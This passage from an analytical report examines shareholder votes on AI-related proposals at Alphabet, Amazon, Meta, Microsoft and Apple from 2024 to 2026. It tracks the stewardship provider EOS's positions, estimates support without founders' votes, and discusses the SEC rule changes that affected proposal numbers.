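Meta could settle the matter by publishing results for each class of shares. The Irish fund voted for another proposal at the same meeting that asked Meta to do this. In both years, the fund also supported proposals at Meta and Alphabet to give every share one vote. In 2023 those proposals received 28% of the vote at Meta and 31% at Alphabet. Insiders cast about 70% of the votes at Meta, so 28% would mean that nearly all the other shareholders who voted were in favour.

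Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held about 51% of its votes in 2024. If they opposed every proposal and turnout among other shareholders was between 66% and 79%, support among those other shareholders was roughly 42% to 46% for the misinformation report, 43% to 48% for the human rights impact assessment, and only 17% to 19% for the change to the audit committee's charter. Most other shareholders also rejected the charter change, which EOS's clients supported, so the founders' votes do not explain its defeat.

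## Votes at the same companies in 2025 and 2026

EOS has published its position on four AI proposals that went to a vote at the five companies in 2025 and 2026. All four votes were in spring 2026, and clients' policies supported all four proposals. One concerned the outside data that Meta uses to train AI. The other three concerned how Alphabet, Amazon and Meta will meet their climate commitments as AI needs more energy.

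Much less information is available for 2025. Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes report that EOS supported child safety reports at Alphabet and Meta and an emissions report at Amazon, but they report no EOS recommendation on an AI proposal at any of the five companies. One client's votes at Microsoft give some indication of EOS's view there. No document giving EOS's advice on the other proposals was found, so the table marks its position on them as "not found".

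| Meeting | Request | EOS's position | Total support | Support without founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2025 | Report on acquiring and using data for AI | Not found | About 11% | – |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Report on climate commitments and data centres | Not found | 20.1% | – |
| Meta, May 2025 | Report on data used for AI | Not found | 9.9% | – |
| Meta, May 2025 | Report on deepfakes | Not found | – | – |
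| Alphabet, June 2025 | Human rights impact assessment of AI-driven advertising | Not found | 14.3% | – |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Report on data used for AI | Not found | 12.4% | – |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Report on AI bias against religious or political views | Not found | 0.46% | – |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Report on climate goals | Not found | 8.2% | – |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Report on preloading AI apps on Android | Not found | 342 votes | – |
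| Microsoft, late 2025 | Report on checks against misuse of AI and cloud products | Not stated; one client voted for | 26.3% | – |
| Amazon, May 2026 | Report on climate commitments and AI energy use | For | 18.4% | – |
| Amazon, May 2026 | Worker-oriented advisory council on AI | Not found | 0.001% | – |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on data used for AI | For | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on climate commitments and AI energy use | For | 6.9% | 22% |
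| Meta, May 2026 | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | Not found | 6.6% | 21% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on climate commitments and AI energy use | For | 7.4% | 19% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on water use and AI | Not found | 1.5% | 4% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on data privacy, including government use of its AI | Not found | 6.0% | 15% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Not found | 3.7% | 10% |
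| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | Not found | 9.3% | 24% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on data used for AI | Not found | 12.3% | 31% |

Total support is the votes for a proposal divided by all votes for and against it. The last column is an estimate that assumes the founders voted all their shares against. For Meta, the estimate comes from a governance newsletter, *Meta AGM Results*, which subtracts Mark Zuckerberg's votes from the totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

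The Alphabet estimates use the same method. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 52.7% of 14.18 billion votes, or about 7.47 billion. The proposal on AI data received 1.51 billion votes for and 10.81 billion against. Subtracting the founders' votes from those against leaves 3.34 billion, so support among the other votes is 1.51 ÷ (1.51 + 3.34), or 31%. The article's figure is 38% because it excludes all holders' ten-vote shares, not just those of Page and Brin.

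The 2026 rows are probably complete for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, reports average support of 7.6% for AI proposals at the three companies. The rows here have the same average if we exclude the data privacy proposal, which Glass Lewis may not have counted as an AI proposal. The 2025 rows are less complete, especially for Amazon and Microsoft.

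Two of the results reveal almost nothing about investors' views. A shareholder raised the Android proposal at Alphabet's meeting. It was not in the proxy statement, so shareholders who had voted in advance could not consider it, and Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025) records 342 votes in favour and 12.5 billion against. Amazon's figure of 0.001% suggests that something similar happened there. Probably few investors saw the Amazon proposal, though Glass Lewis treats the result as a sign that they are reluctant to override boards.

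### Data used to train AI

The National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group behind the 2024 training data proposal at Microsoft, also filed at Alphabet and Meta. It made nearly the same request, for a yearly report on the risks from "unethical or improper usage of external data" in AI. The Alphabet filing cites an Irish inquiry into one of the company's AI models and a settled lawsuit over tracking people in private browsing mode. Its text is in the proposal database of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, as *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

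Barnes and El Moufti write, in a single sentence, that EOS supported the proposal at Meta because the requested report would help shareholders better assess the risks to the company from using external data. This fits EOS's guidelines, because the request is about financial risk and leaves the company to decide how to manage it. But Barnes and El Moufti don't explain what was missing from Meta's existing disclosures, so a reader can't tell how EOS applied its additionality test.

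The same request was on Alphabet's ballot nine days later, but EOS does not report its position on that vote. EOS seems likely to have supported the request, but it takes into account how much a company discloses, and Alphabet may disclose more or less than Meta does.

Among shareholders other than the founders, this was the best-supported AI request at both companies in 2026. These shareholders seem to have judged it separately from its filer's politics, since other proposals from conservative groups got very little support. At Alphabet in 2025, for example, only 0.46% of votes supported a proposal for a report on AI bias against religious or political views. According to PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*, the filer argued that AI companies use vague policies on misinformation and hate speech to censor legitimate opinions. The fund manager Anima voted against the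 proposal because it thought the training data report would address shareholders' concerns more fully.

### Climate commitments and AI's energy use

The climate proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta concern commitments the companies had already made. In 2026, Trillium led the filing at Alphabet and asked how the company would meet its greenhouse gas commitments given the energy demand of AI and new data centres.

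The case was strong at Alphabet. The company aims to halve its emissions between 2019 and 2030, but by 2024 they had risen 51%, according to the filing in PRI's *Enhanced Disclosure of Climate Transition Plans*. To reach its goal, Alphabet would have to cut emissions by about two-thirds in six years. Its board answered that it already reports on its climate plans and progress. Those reports show how far the company is from its goal, but Trillium wanted to know how it would close the gap. Trillium suggested contents such as contingency plans and a stress test, but required none of them.

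Barnes and El Moufti give the same reason for supporting all three proposals. They say the companies' disclosures had "room for improvement" and that better ones would help investors assess whether the companies' actions serve long-term value. They do not compare the companies.

Support was 18.4% at Amazon and about 7% at Alphabet and Meta. Most of the difference comes from the extra votes that founders hold at Alphabet and Meta, whereas Amazon gives each share one vote. Without the founders' votes, support was about 19% at Alphabet and 22% at Meta. Investors therefore took much the same view of all three companies, and most of them disagreed with EOS.

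EOS also supported a 2025 climate proposal asking Amazon to report more fully on emissions from the products it sells. That vote does not show how EOS voted on the data centre proposal at the same meeting.

### AI oversight and government use at Alphabet

EOS's clients supported a proposal in 2024 to add AI to the charter of Alphabet's audit and compliance committee. A similar proposal came up in 2026, but by then the board had reorganised its committees.

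In October 2025 Alphabet's board removed civil and human rights from the audit committee's remit. SHARE (2026), which filed the new proposal with Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension company PFA, argued that this left no committee clearly responsible for the effects of AI on people's rights. It also noted that Meta and Microsoft had already given AI oversight to board committees. Alphabet's board replied that it had enough technical expertise and had created a separate risk and compliance committee, also in October 2025.

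*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with prompting the new committee. That is doubtful, because the filers were objecting to the same reorganisation. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* points out that the risk committee's charter does not cover human rights either.

The reorganisation makes EOS's 2024 position a poor guide to 2026. After it, there was more reason to assign the job to someone, but less reason to choose the audit committee, which no longer handled human rights. Glass Lewis suggests that other investors were also reluctant to add to audit committees' work, which may partly explain the low vote of 3.7%.

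In the data privacy proposal (Proposal 11), Zevin Asset Management and more than 40 other investors asked Alphabet for a report on whether gaps in governance could let Google's products contribute to surveillance, censorship and targeting by governments. They cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2bn cloud contract with the Israeli government. Nolan (2026) reported in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed the proposal. The Anti-Defamation League and the investment adviser JLens opposed it, arguing that it singled out Israel. Alphabet said its privacy safeguards and disclosures were already adequate.

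Barnes and El Moufti name Alphabet among the technology companies that received proposals on human rights in high-risk regions. Proposal 11 is the only item on Alphabet's 2026 ballot that clearly fits that description. They report only that EOS considered such proposals case by case, because some were overly prescriptive or had no clear financial relevance, and do not say how clients' policies applied to Proposal 11.

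### Microsoft and Apple

The evidence is slightly better for a related proposal at Microsoft. LGPS Central, which pools the investments of local government pension funds in the English Midlands, voted for a report on how well Microsoft prevents customers from misusing its AI and cloud products, according to its *Stewardship Update* for the last quarter of 2025. It thought Microsoft had disclosed too little about its checks on customers, especially in areas affected by conflict. It also voted for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems, including the choice of data centre sites. The proposals received 26.3% and 27.5% of the vote.

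For companies outside the UK, LGPS Central considers EOS's advice before voting. EOS therefore probably recommended support, but LGPS Central does not say what EOS advised and could have voted differently. EOS's latest seasonal review covers only the first half of 2026, so it does not include Microsoft's next annual meeting, usually held in December.

At Apple, an AI proposal received about 37% support in 2024, and a very different one received about 11% in 2025. The unions' 2024 proposal covered Apple's use of AI in general, while the 2025 proposal, from the National Legal and Policy Center, was about how Apple acquires and uses data for AI. The lower vote therefore does not show that investors had lost interest in the unions' request. EOS's reviews do not give its position on the 2025 proposal, or on any AI proposal at Apple in 2026.

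### What changed when proposals came back

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The averages combine different requests, so votes on repeated proposals are better evidence of whether investors changed their minds.

| Proposal | Total support | Change in the request | Known EOS position |
|---|---|---|---|
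| AI data, Alphabet | 12.4% in 2025, 12.3% in 2026 | Same central wording | None |
| AI data, Meta | 9.9% in 2025, 10.2% in 2026 | Same central wording | For in 2026 |
| Climate and AI, Amazon | 20.1% in 2025, 18.4% in 2026 | Same proposal, according to Glass Lewis | For in 2026 |
| Climate goals, Alphabet | 8.2% in 2025, 7.4% in 2026 | Same subject | For in 2026 |
| Advertising and human rights, Alphabet | 18.6% in 2024, 14.3% in 2025 | Very similar | Clients for in 2024 |
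| AI misinformation, Alphabet | About 18% in 2024, 9.3% in 2026 | Same subject, new filer | Clients for in 2024 |
| Audit committee charter, Alphabet | 7.4% in 2024, 3.7% in 2026 | More focus on human rights, and new board committees | Clients for in 2024 |

Most of the decline came after 2024. Average support for the four proposals on the ballot in both years was about 12.7% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. The overall average fell more because the 2026 ballots included new proposals with very little support, such as those on water and the Amazon advisory council.

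Support among Alphabet's shareholders other than the founders has fallen since 2024, so the founders' votes do not explain the decline. Calculated as in the first table, this support fell from between 42% and 46% in 2024 to about 24% in 2026 for the misinformation report, and from between 17% and 19% to about 10% for the charter change. The board's reorganisation may explain some of the fall for the charter change. The fall for the misinformation report looks more like a real loss of support, although what Alphabet published in the meantime may have satisfied some investors.

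EOS's own position is harder to compare because, for every repeated proposal except the one on training data, it is available for only one of the two votes. On training data, its position appears steady. Federated Hermes Limited voted for the report at Microsoft in December 2024, and clients' policies supported nearly the same request at Meta in 2026. EOS may have continued to support the misinformation report at Alphabet, or it may have changed its position, as Federated Hermes Limited did at Microsoft.

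### Fewer proposals

EOS's US totals cover shareholder proposals on all subjects in the first half of each year. EOS recommended voting against management on 368 of 571 proposals (64%) in 2023 and 245 of 473 (52%) in 2025. In 2026, clients' policies supported 226 of 404 (56%). EOS's 2025 review gives no US figure for 2024.

These percentages cover votes on pay, voting rights, climate and many other subjects, so they are not a support rate for AI proposals. The 2026 figure also counts support for proposals rather than votes against management. The two measures are nearly the same when boards oppose the proposals, as they usually do, but EOS has not confirmed that it counts them in the same way.

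The number of proposals fell by 29% between 2023 and 2026. Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes attribute the 2025 decline partly to new guidance from regulators and to lawsuits against shareholders in 2024. The SEC's 2025 guidance made it easier for companies to exclude proposals on broad social issues that were not significant to their own business. In one of the lawsuits, ExxonMobil sued Arjuna Capital, the firm behind the early AI misinformation proposals, over a climate proposal.

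A bigger procedural change followed in November 2025, when the SEC stopped reviewing most companies' requests to exclude proposals for the 2026 season. Until then, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked the SEC's staff to confirm that the staff would not object. The change left most of these decisions to the companies themselves.

The effect is clearest at Amazon. In 2025 it tried to exclude 12 proposals. The SEC's staff agreed on five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote, compared with the two or three expected at the previous year's rate. Glass Lewis does not list the subjects of those seven, so it is unclear whether any concerned AI. Alphabet tried to exclude one proposal each year, and Meta tried to exclude two in 2025 and none in 2026, so the change probably had little effect on their ballots.

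AI proposals became more common despite all this. Their number at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time in 2026.

Some of these proposals may not return, because an older SEC rule lets companies exclude a repeated proposal that received too few votes. The threshold is 5% after one vote in the past five years, 15% after two and 25% after three or more. Alphabet's advertising proposal received 14.3% at its third vote in 2025, which may be why it was absent in 2026. The training data proposals at Alphabet and Meta have had two votes and remain below 15%, so both companies could exclude them in 2027 if the rule stays the same. The rule counts the founders' votes, without which both proposals would have been well above the threshold.
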